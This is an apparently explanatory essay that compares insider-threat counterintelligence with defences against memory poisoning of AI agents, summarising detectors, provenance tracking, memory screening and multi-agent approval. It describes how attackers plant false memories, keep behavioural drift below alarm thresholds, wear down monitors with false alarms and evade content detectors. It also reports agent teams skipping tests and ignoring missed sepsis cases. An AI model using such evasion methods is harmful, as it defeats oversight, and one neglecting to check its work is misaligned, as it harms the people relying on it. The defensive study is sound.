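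The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *NITTF Insider Threat Guide* (2024) shows the logs flowing into a central hub, along with personnel records, security files, law-enforcement data and tips. A hub should bring together records like the CIA's memoranda about Aldrich Ames's drinking, which never reached the managers who gave him a counterintelligence post. The guide also assures staff that programmes exist to detect "anomalous behavior, not to monitor people". This promises employees some privacy, but an AI agent has no private life to exclude, so for an agent it only describes what the monitoring does.

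Reports from colleagues can help expose the manipulation of an AI agent, as they can with a human employee. If the building firm had told staff whom to ask, an employee who saw an unfamiliar name among the recipients of the price list could have exposed the stranger with one question.

The proposal by Pistillo and colleagues to monitor AI models continuously draws partly on these standards. The standards list what a programme must do, but they are not evidence that programmes catch insiders.

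### The critical path and its evidence

To decide what to look for in this information, many analysts use a model of how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one, from Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). In the model, the person brings a predisposition to the job, comes under stress, and behaves in ways that worry others, and the organisation responds poorly, roughly in that order.

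| Element | Examples in people | What an AI agent's owner could use |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | Psychiatric disorder, past rule-breaking, risky contacts | Test results, and a list of who can send it text |
| Stress | Bereavement, debt, a bad performance review | Almost nothing |
| Concerning behaviour | Security violations, quarrels, unreported travel | Logs of files, recipients, payments and memory changes |
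| Poor response | Ignored warnings, a careless investigation, a humiliating dismissal | Records of alarms that nobody followed up |

The first two elements depend on a person's life history. The third can partly be seen in logs, and the fourth concerns the employer, so it applies whether the insider is a person or a program. A humiliating dismissal won't embitter the building firm's agent, but ignoring an alarm would harm the firm, just as ignoring a report about Robert Hanssen harmed the FBI.

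The model draws on studies of past offenders. Shaw and Sellers report that 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another set of cases, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. In a study of attacks on computer systems, about 80% of the offenders had already come to their employer's attention, for anything from lateness to security violations.

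Those numbers describe people who did harm. To predict harm, an analyst also needs to know how common the same signs are among everyone else. Suppose 60% of loyal employees also had a bad experience at work over the same period. Then knowing that someone had one would multiply the odds that they are a spy by only 0.92/0.60, or about 1.5. Spies are so rare that this person would still be very unlikely to be one. Shaw and Sellers say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act.

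When the Defense Department was considering psychological screening for all applicants, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) at one of its research centres reviewed the unclassified literature and interviewed nine experts for *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*. They found solid evidence that personality and mental health are related to the risk of insider attacks, but much of it came from case studies and from assessments made after the event. They judged screening on that scale premature, partly because applicants would probably misrepresent themselves. In the preface, the centre's director calls the critical path a descriptive framework and not a predictive model.

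Its creators don't claim much more for it. Shaw calls it "a useful heuristic" in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*. More than 2,000 practitioners have trained in it, and their suggestions have led to new elements, such as stress from mergers and from the pandemic. Additions like these will make the model fit more of the known cases, but each one also makes it fit more people who will never harm anyone.

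The part that depends on logs has a little more direct support. Shaw and Sellers report that in attacks on financial firms, the insider's planning was noticeable in only 37% of cases, usually online. A manipulated agent is even harder to detect, because the stranger does the planning, on a computer that the building firm can't monitor.

### When the baseline moves too

Monitoring software usually learns what is normal for a user and raises an alarm when behaviour departs from it. It has to keep updating that baseline, or every new project would trigger an alarm. Often it does this by comparing the current week with the average of the last few weeks, which makes slow change harder to detect.

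Say the building firm counts the files its agent sends to outsiders each week. It expresses the count in standard deviations, the usual size of the week-to-week variation, above the original average. An outsider then pushes the figure up by 0.1 standard deviations a week. Ignoring random variation, the figure in week *t* is:

x(t) = 0.1t

If an agent's behaviour shifts by 0.1 standard deviations each week, it has moved by 0.1 × t in week t. The average of the previous four weeks is 0.1 × (t − 2.5), so the gap between this week and that average is always 0.25. Ordinary random variation gives the same gap a standard deviation of about 1.1, so nobody would notice it. After a year the agent's behaviour has moved by 5.2 standard deviations, and comparing each week with the previous four still doesn't reveal the change.

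A fixed baseline solves this, and quality engineers have a standard way to use one, called a cumulative sum. It adds up small departures from the original average until they amount to something:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 0.5), with an alarm when S reaches 5

Subtracting 0.5 each week lets small departures pass, and the "max" stops quiet weeks from building up credit against later bad ones.

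| Week | Shift from the original average | Gap from the last four weeks | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 |

The alarm sounds in week 15, though random variation could make it come some weeks earlier or later and would also cause false alarms. If the weekly figures are independent and follow a normal distribution, one such sum raises a false alarm about once every 930 weeks. A firm that tracked 100 unrelated measures would get one roughly every nine weeks, which is still manageable.

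Going more slowly helps the attacker less than one might expect. At 0.02 standard deviations a week, the alarm sounds in week 47, when the total shift is only 0.94. Stopping early works better, because the sum never starts to grow if the shift levels off at 0.5 or below, again ignoring random variation. By subtracting 0.5, the owner has in effect agreed to tolerate that much misbehaviour.

### Learning looks like drift

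A fixed baseline can cause false alarms, because an agent with a memory is supposed to change. If the building firm wins two large customers, its agent will send more files, and the cumulative sum will rise just as it did under attack. It will also rise if the agent learns that one supplier likes drawings attached, or if the developer updates the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes agents that drift from their goals with no attacker involved.

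An owner who gets such an alarm will usually find a good reason for it and reset the baseline. This is risky because whatever the agent is doing that day becomes the new normal. If one outsider's requests account for part of the increase, they become part of the new baseline along with the new customers' requests. It's safer to reset only after someone has explained where the increase came from, and to keep the old baseline for comparison. That takes work, and people will be tempted to skip it after many alarms have had innocent explanations.

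Using early behaviour as a baseline also means assuming that it was not compromised. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, so a baseline of her behaviour there would have been that of a spy from the first day. An AI agent that stored a false record in its first week would pose the same problem.

A more basic difficulty is that the behaviour of the building firm's agent did not gradually worsen over the five weeks of patient correspondence. The agent answered mail as usual and then sent one file to one wrong address, so no weekly count would have moved enough to matter. Its memory did change step by step, which makes the memory the better thing to watch. Yang and colleagues do this in their experiments by comparing snapshots of an agent's memory from before and after an attack. They also distinguish the original record's survival from its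 spread into entries that the agent writes or rewrites later. But they know what they planted, while the firm would see "approved contact" among that week's other new notes and would still have to think to question it.

### DriftGuard's comparison

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that avoids the moving baseline by comparing the agent with itself at the same moment, with one memory altered. In the paper, "memory drift" means any case in which a false or misleading record diverts the agent from its task, and the detector doesn't measure slow change.

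The expensive part happens before the detector goes into use:

1. The researchers restore an agent to the moment just before an action, when it has retrieved four memories, and let it finish the task.
2. They return to the same moment. Another language model rewrites one of the four memories, taking out anything that looks like a harmful instruction or association and keeping the ordinary facts. The agent then finishes the task again.
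3. They compare the two runs on four points. Did the next action change, for instance in the choice of tool or the destination of a file? Did a successful attack now fail? Did a breach of the rules disappear? Did a failed task now succeed?
4. They do this three times for each memory and take the majority answer on each point.

A fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns to predict the four answers from the task, the history so far and the retrieved memories. In live use, it estimates four probabilities for each memory without any reruns. If the highest reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites that memory before the agent uses it.

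The next table shows how well the detector finds harmful memories when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. The agent is GPT-5.6 Luna. For comparison, Claude Opus 5 ranked the same memories after seeing some worked examples. MINJA and AgentPoison are earlier attacks, and MPBench is the benchmark from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The last column is calculated from the others using the base-rate formula applied earlier to polygraphs.

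| Test set | Share of memories that are harmful | Found by Claude Opus 5 | Found by DriftGuard | DriftGuard's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53.2% | 66.8% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 19% |

With the other two agents Pan and colleagues tried, the share of harmful memories found fell as low as 48%. Harmful memories should be much rarer in an ordinary office than in these test sets. If one retrieved memory in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one in 100 flagged memories would actually be harmful.

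A wrong flag only leads a model to rewrite a note, but unnecessary rewrites still do harm. When Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that the system rewrote nearly everything, the agents' success at their tasks collapsed.

### Does it beat reading the memories?

The simplest alternative is to have a language model read the retrieved memories and pick out suspicious ones. Pan and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. An agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One is a harmless decoy that looks odd and scores high on the usual measures of suspicion. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only altering the routine one stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

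They also compared complete defences. These are the results on one benchmark, Mem2ActBench, against dormant false memories like those Pulipaka and colleagues planted. They measured the costs separately, on 100 tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Added time per task | Added tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 11.5% | 0 | 0 |
| SMSR, which repeats retrieval and reruns the agent | 52.7% | 24.3% | 17.2 s | 1,842 |
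| A language model that reads the memories | 13.9% | 39.5% | 8.5 s | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard, another published defence | 11.7% | 42.7% | 6.2 s | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 3.3% | 56.1% | 1.5 s | 986 |

DriftGuard came first in all nine combinations of benchmark and attack, but the result above was one of its better ones. On another benchmark, STATE-Bench, the same attack succeeded 23.4% of the time without a defence, 11.0% with the model that reads memories as the defence, and 6.2% with DriftGuard. Testing each memory live by rerunning the task would take about 20 times as long as using DriftGuard, not counting the many reruns needed to train DriftGuard.

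In live use, DriftGuard also only reads text, but it reads more of it, including what the agent has done so far. It was also trained on experiments that showed which records change behaviour. This training probably helps, because Claude Opus 5 had the same information as the small model and did worse. The history also seems to help. When the researchers removed it, the detector's average precision on AgentPoison, which summarises the share of flags that are correct across all thresholds, dropped from 0.61 to 0.47.

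The building firm's case would be a hard test for this method, because the firm has many true notes of the same form as the harmful one, and altering any of them would change who gets the price list. DriftGuard's other three answers depend on someone knowing that an attack succeeded, a rule was broken or a task failed. Researchers know this in a benchmark, but nobody at the firm knew that the stranger was an outsider. A detector trained on other attacks might still have learned to flag notes that add recipients to a list, but the results don't show that it has.

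### Traces in the tool log

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies a promising pattern in the log of an agent's actions, which an owner could check without reading the agent's memories. An agent that has stored an attacker's email address must look it up before it can send anything there, so the log should show a memory lookup followed by an email.

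Monitoring can reveal a slow change in behaviour. In 289 successful attacks where the agent could get the address only through a logged lookup, the agent always made that lookup first. Leong admits that this is nearly true by definition. A classifier trained on the logs reached an AUROC of 0.99, but it was separating successful attacks from failed ones, and its training data included no sessions free of poisoning.

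Harmless agents also look things up before sending email, so flagging this pattern produces false alarms. In an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 runs, the false-alarm rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6% across models. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be correct. A rule against outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders, and requiring both signs still flagged 45% of them. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

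The pattern also disappears when an agent doesn't have to look up its memories. In many systems, the surrounding software selects relevant records and adds them to the prompt, so the agent's tool-call log contains no lookup. When Leong delivered a false record this way, the attack worked in 33 of 40 runs on GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 on GPT-4o. A tool-call log alone would therefore miss the retrieval on HERMES, which loads its memory automatically and was easier to poison than OpenClaw.

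An owner can easily close this gap by logging every memory retrieval, including those the agent didn't request. Common standards for recording what software does already have a separate entry type for this. The entries show which record the agent had been given when it acted, which an investigator needs to know to trace a known incident to its cause, but they don't show which retrievals are harmful.

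### Attackers who know the detector

Someone who knows how an agent's owner monitors it can act before the owner records a baseline, keep each measured change within the tolerated range, or do the harm through something the owner doesn't measure. An attacker can also set off harmless alarms until the owner gets tired of them and raises the threshold. Pan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often as they raised their own threshold.

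Some attacks have already been designed to evade detectors that read content. Pan and colleagues mention two published examples: MAFIA, which writes false records specifically to get past an audit, and MemCollusion, which assembles harmful instructions from innocent-looking fragments. There is less evidence on how DriftGuard handles such attacks, because its main experiments used three fixed attacks that represent different methods but didn't adjust to the detector.

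DriftGuard's training alters one memory at a time, which is a weakness an informed attacker might look for. If harm needs two records together, altering either one prevents it, and the comparison works, provided the rewriting model can tell what to remove from a harmless-looking fragment. If either record can cause the harm alone, altering one leaves the other to cause it, so both look harmless. Deleting duplicate entries one at a time can mislead an owner for the same reason. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions between memories. An attacker may not need to plant the duplicates, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an agent that acts on a planted instruction may write it into memory again.

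Leong can make a firmer claim about the pattern in the tool log. If a logged lookup is the only way the agent can get the planted address, an attacker who avoids the lookup to evade detection also makes the attack fail. An attacker who can get the address to the agent another way escapes detection.

Nobody seems to have tested a cumulative-sum alarm against someone deliberately changing an agent's behaviour slowly. The experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give an automated attacker the baseline and the alarm threshold, let it manipulate an agent for fifty simulated weeks while the agent also handled ordinary business, and record how much the attacker stole before the first alarm that an employee couldn't explain away.

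## Which safeguards work whatever the motive?

An attacker who knows what an alarm measures can stay below its threshold. Security offices also use older rules that don't depend on detecting anything. These rules limit what any one person can see, do or vouch for, and they apply equally to a traitor, a careless employee and an honest employee who has been fooled. The building firm's AI agent is most like the employee who has been fooled.

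### Need-to-know

Under a need-to-know rule, people can read a document only if they have the clearance and their work requires it. Robert Hanssen read thousands of FBI documents that had nothing to do with his job, which is what such a rule should prevent. The rule does much less against someone like Ana Montes, who could spy within her normal duties, because it only limits how much she could pass on.

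Software engineers call their version least privilege, which means a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, applies this to three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, reading untrusted content, and communicating with the outside world. The building firm's agent had all three. If it had only been able to draft emails for an employee to send, a false record could not have made it send the price list itself.

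The brief also suggests allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Like any limit on access, this works only if the agent can't edit it. It would have failed at the building firm, where the list of approved contacts was in the agent's own notes.

An agent without an email tool can't send email. It's harder to know how much useful work the owner gives up by withholding the tool. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting each permission for one task and then revoking it, but notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

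Need-to-know can also apply to what an agent remembers. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) calls this "Data Isolation". In its example, a legal research agent learns a sealed witness's identity on Monday and leaks it on Friday while helping with something else. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly authorises sharing.

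Whether separate memories stop manipulation depends on how the owner divides them. In the hospital experiment by Sunil and colleagues, all staff shared one memory, so one user's misleading queries could affect the answers a colleague received. Giving each user a separate memory should have confined the damage to the attacker. Dividing memory by task would help less. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted records seldom affected unrelated tasks. A related task would still need the memory that holds the false record. The building firm's agent, for example, would have had to open its contact notes to send out a price list.

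Separation also makes the agent less useful. If a supplier writes that the bricks will be late, the agent can't warn the customer unless someone has let it use the supplier's messages in the customer's task.

### From contact reports to provenance

Staff with clearances report their foreign contacts so that a security officer can notice a relationship before it becomes an obligation, but this relies on the person being cultivated to make the report. With an AI agent, the surrounding software can record where every memory came from, known as its provenance, without the agent's help. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent memory, holds that users should be able to inspect this provenance and have memories corrected or deleted.

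Recording who wrote each entry isn't enough. Suppose the building firm's agent summarises the stranger's emails, then uses the summary to update its contact list. A label naming the agent as the list's author would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the information came from the stranger.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a way to carry the origin forward. When the agent writes a new record, the software also stores a list of its "parents", the earlier records that the model had in front of it at the time. Each parent gets a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new record. Every record also has a risk level, from 0 for something the user wrote to 3 for material from outside. The new record's level follows from a simple rule:

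Risk of new record = highest risk among parents whose weight is above τ

A parent counts only if its link to the new record has a weight above the threshold τ. The rule takes the highest risk among these parents, so one influential outside source is enough to mark the new record, however many trusted sources went into it. The mark survives any number of summaries, as long as every link in the chain has a weight above τ. A cryptographic signature covers the label, so nobody can change it later without detection.

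The agent can still read marked records and use them to answer questions. But when it tries to do something sensitive, such as sending an email or making a payment, a program outside the model checks which memories supplied the details of the action. If the recipient's address came from an outsider, the program can block the action, ask the user, or substitute an address from an approved source.

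This would have stopped the price list from reaching the stranger. It would also have delayed the list for every genuine customer whose address first arrived by email, until an employee confirmed the address. For a firm with a few dozen customers, confirming addresses is a modest amount of work, and each confirmed address then has a trusted origin for next time.

Ouyang and Hou compared their method with simpler ones. The last column covers 13 sensitive tasks in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together.

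| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks kept | Mixed tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures showing who wrote each record | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | not tested |
| MemLineage | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |
| Refusing sensitive actions whenever untrusted material is present | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
| Withholding all memory | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | not tested |

These tests used fixed scripts instead of a live model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would stop a real attacker. In a small test on a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

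Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tasks with an agent they had set up to trust whatever its tools returned. Without a defence, all six attacks succeeded and the agent completed two of the users' original tasks. With MemLineage, no attack succeeded. The agent still completed only two tasks when MemLineage just refused bad payments, but four when it could substitute details from a trusted bill. The researchers told MemLineage which bills to trust. A real firm would have to connect MemLineage to its own invoices and customer records.

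### How an origin gets lost

The method depends on a complete list of parents and correct weights. If the agent writes a record without listing its source, the default rule treats the record as trusted because no risky parent is listed. An attacker can also try to keep an outside source's measured influence just below the threshold.

Long chains of summaries cause a similar problem without any special effort by the attacker. Suppose a second model estimates the weights, starting at 0.9 and giving each later link 30% less. The weight of link *k* is then:

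w(k) = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The fifth link has a weight of about 0.22. If τ is 0.3, that link no longer counts, and a record descended from a stranger's email becomes trusted. Raising the threshold therefore weakens the protection, although it sounds stricter.

The owner can avoid this by giving every parent a weight of 1, but outside origins then spread to anything the agent writes after reading outside material. An agent that mostly answers mail would soon have few unmarked notes. Another strict setting refuses any sensitive action based on a record with no known parent. In the tests, this closed the gap left by missing parents but also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which the user had directly told the agent to send an email.

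### Deciding what to save

*MemLineage* lets the agent store almost anything but restricts what the agent can do with the stored records. AM-Sentry, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tries to keep bad records out of memory and screens the remaining records when the agent retrieves them.

The attacks it faced resemble the building firm's problem. They arrived as emails and calendar invitations. Some gave orders, while others politely stated the same change as fact. Without a defence, agents stored the false content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. Asking a model to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite versions.

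AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 for its future usefulness, its reliability, its type and its origin. Two formulas then decide:

Value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability

Danger = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves a memory if its value score is above 0.4 and its danger score is below 0.6. Instructions score 1.0 for type and contact details score 0.1. For origin, the user scores 1.0, a client 0.5 and an untrusted sender 0.2. An instruction from an untrusted sender therefore has a danger score of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the system rejects it.

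The stranger's entry in the building firm's notes would get through. As a contact detail from an untrusted sender, it scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for danger. If the model rated the contact as essential, the entry would score at least 0.6 for value, even with zero reliability. The formula treats contact details as nearly harmless, although an attacker needs only a false address to receive a price list.

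The strictest level has a better chance, because it scores each memory on a seven-item checklist and rejects any that does badly on whether it could change the agent's behaviour or redirect messages. A second model checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. On GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this level let through an average of 15% of the false memories. Adding the screen at retrieval cut the whole attack's success rate to below 12%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, let through 77% of the false memories, but with the screen the whole attack succeeded only 20% of the time.

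The measured loss of usefulness was small. With A-Mem, one of the five memory systems, a score for how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The loss was larger with Llama, which blocked many legitimate memories.

But the test covered one simulated working week with 32 emails and calendar entries. A week is too short to show what happens when an agent needs something months after declining to save it. The researchers also chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did know could present an instruction as a contact detail.

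For the building firm, restricting actions looks like the better first defence, because an employee can still confirm a customer's address that MemLineage wrongly treats as untrusted. If AM-Sentry wrongly rejects the address, the agent has no address to confirm.

### Validating the source

Besides recording who told them something, intelligence services test a source's reliability over time and look for corroboration, as Mulligan describes. They do this because sources sometimes invent reports to earn more money, to avoid being dropped, or to help the other side, which they now work for. The best corroboration comes from someone with different access. For example, an intercepted phone call might be fake, but someone inside the organisation may know whether the call took place, even without knowing what was said.

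An AI agent can do the same by checking a claim against something the outsider didn't supply. If a supplier's email announces new bank details, the agent should confirm them using the phone number in the signed contract, not the one in the email. The SEA tests of persuasion showed that agents seldom check unless they are made to, so the software that controls payments should enforce this rule.

A reliable source can still be out of date. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept relying on old information after evidence had contradicted it. No attacker was involved. Their system checks the records behind an action before the agent carries it out:

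1. It changes or removes one record at a time and sees whether the agent's planned action changes.
2. It checks the records that matter, by looking up facts that a computer can verify and asking the developer about anything that depends on their wishes.
3. It saves the correction, so that the old record doesn't mislead the agent again.
4. It has the agent plan again, and checks the new plan before allowing it.

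On 150 coding tasks with faulty records, the agent with this system did the right thing 93.3% of the time and took no unsafe actions. Without the system, it did the right thing 38.7% of the time. Those are large gains, but a program can look up many facts about code, such as whether a branch is protected, while only an employee can say whether the firm approved a contact. The first step is probably the most useful part for an office agent, because it limits the questions to records that would change what the agent does.

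### A fresh start

Organisations rotate staff partly to break up private arrangements with outsiders and partly so that someone new to the post can review the work. Hanssen spent six years in one post without supervision. But rotation does not reliably stop deliberate spying. Aldrich Ames continued to spy after he moved from Washington to Rome.

An AI agent's owner can erase its memory and keep using the agent, which no employer can do with a person. If the manipulation exists only in the stored records, deleting all of them ends it, but replacing the model and keeping the records would not.

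Clearing memory at intervals also limits how long a false record can do harm. If a record has a 5% chance of causing harm in each independent session, clearing memory after 10 sessions instead of 30 cuts the chance of any harm from 79% to 40%. However, the attacker can write another false record after each clearing, so this safeguard only makes them repeat the work.

Erasing memory is a severe loss for an agent that is useful because it remembers. In the tests by Ouyang and Hou, withholding memory blocked all three attacks but also prevented all four harmless tasks. Erasing memory may also make the next attack easier, because it deletes legitimate records like those that crowded out the false ones in the hospital experiment.

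A sensible compromise is to clear the agent's notes but reload facts from records that outsiders can't edit, such as signed contracts and the firm's customer database. The agent would still lose anything it had learned only from correspondence, like which customer prefers a phone call. The owner can do without persistent memory for jobs that rarely depend on earlier work, such as summarising a single document.

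### Two approvals, one mistake

A bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer, so that a thief has to corrupt or deceive both. The rule depends on the two judging independently. People sometimes collude, and family or friends recruited 30 of the 209 American spies in Herbig's study. Two copies of a model can make the same mistake for the same reason, even without colluding.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

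Both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1% of false claims. If their errors are identical, both accept 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 4.2% (0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09).

In practice, copies of a model make many of the same errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had models infer what their teammates were doing in cooperative games. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies would all be wrong fell only from 16% to 9%, so the stronger model's copies shared most of their remaining errors. If their errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen to 0.15%.

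Using a different developer's model for the second approval can make the two models' errors less similar, but it may not stop many more false claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or underlying architecture. Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% on that measure and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% on another. Each checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. These tests used simple true-or-false claims, so the figures may not hold for approving payments.

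The approver's sources may matter even more than the choice of model. Two completely different models would both approve sending the price list if they read the same contact notes. The second approver needs the original emails or the firm's customer database, and should not see the first agent's conclusion before reaching its own.

Human approval is useful because people have different weaknesses from a model, but they get tired. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. The building firm would therefore do better to ask an employee about each new recipient than about every email.

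### Who checks the whole job?

Adding agents can also make each one check less. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

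With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

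The records of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it and often treated it as outside their part of the work.

Of the safeguards tested, reviews are the most similar to two-person approval, and they didn't reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, peer review by programmers, and review by the manager, and told some reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, worked much better. Having the manager also write down the safety requirements at the start worked best.

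The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of the gain remained after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain in points | Gain not explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
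| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Written safety requirements | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit seems to come from getting someone to check the whole program and fix it. The written requirements instead seem to have made each programmer more cautious. The evidence from the news task is weaker, because the lead alone helped inconsistently and differences in checking explained less of the gap. Even with both changes, the Opus 4.6 team remained 8 points behind the single agent.

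Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and nobody was trying to deceive the teams. The safety lead in their study could find the harm by running the program on patient records and counting the missed cases. A safety lead at the building firm would have no such test for a false contact, so it would need the authority to hold back the price list and an employee it could ask about the unfamiliar name.

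## What should follow when a manipulated agent is found?

Switching off a manipulated AI agent prevents further harm, but the owner still has to find out what the agent has already done. An intelligence service has the same problem after it catches a spy, so it carries out a damage assessment to find out what the spy saw and changed, and which decisions other people based on the results.

### The Ames damage assessment

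After Aldrich Ames's arrest in 1994, a team of intelligence analysts and operations officers spent about a year and a half assessing the damage. Deutch (1995), then the CIA's director, summarised the results in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*. Ames had identified the CIA's sources, which led to executions and left Washington knowing less about Moscow. He had also revealed how the CIA finds and runs its sources. Knowing both, Moscow could feed Washington selected information through sources it controlled.

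That information was hard to trace because other people had already used it in their own work. The CIA memorandum *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (January 1995) describes the team's method. The team asked military intelligence offices which reports from 1985 to 1994 had strongly affected their programmes, policies or doctrine. It planned to compare these reports with the files on the sources Ames had betrayed, looking for signs that someone had doctored the information after the betrayal, and then to go back to the readers to work out the effect. Starting from important decisions spared the team from tracing every report.

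According to Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the CIA had passed on 35 reports without properly disclosing that they came from Soviet double agents, and another 60 from sources it had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to the president. The tainted material led the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military strength, according to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996). Senator Arlen Specter suggested that this led to billions of dollars in needless weapons, but Deutch said the effect on individual programmes ranged from negligible to marginal.

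Graves argues that an agency would need a similar review if it found that an AI model had distorted its analysis. The developer can repair the model, but only the agency can withdraw an intelligence estimate or reopen a judgement that relied on it. So before anything goes wrong, the agency needs to start recording which documents the model helps to write.

The lost price list is the obvious damage at the building firm, but the stranger also asked about delivery dates and corrected a phone number. An employee may since have called that number to confirm something else, so the firm has to check both what the agent sent and what people did with its notes.

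### The order of work

For an AI agent, the work has four stages, and the order matters.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The owner pauses the agent and copies its memory, logs, instructions and settings. An agent that keeps working keeps changing its memory, and a hasty deletion can destroy the best clue.
2. **Find the responsible records.** This includes anything the agent later wrote on the basis of the first false one.
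3. **Review the agent's actions since the first false record.** The owner reverses what it can and warns anyone affected by the rest.
4. **Restore a clean state.** The owner also closes the route the attacker used, or the same thing can happen again.

Pausing the agent doesn't have to alert the attacker. The FBI had to leave Ana Montes at work while it watched her, but the building firm could pause its agent and let a copy without access to real files keep answering the stranger.

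### How MemAudit finds the responsible records

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, describe a method for the second stage. It starts from harm that someone has already noticed. The agent repeats the harmful task once for each memory it retrieved, each time without that memory:

Influence of a record = harm in the original run − harm without the record

Harm is 1 if the attacker's result occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so a record scores 1 if removing it prevents the harm. The method adds up these scores over all the known incidents. A second score measures how far a record contradicts others on similar subjects. After putting both on the same scale, the method combines them:

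Suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × inconsistency

The owner deletes the most suspicious records only after scoring all of them, because an early deletion would change the later results.

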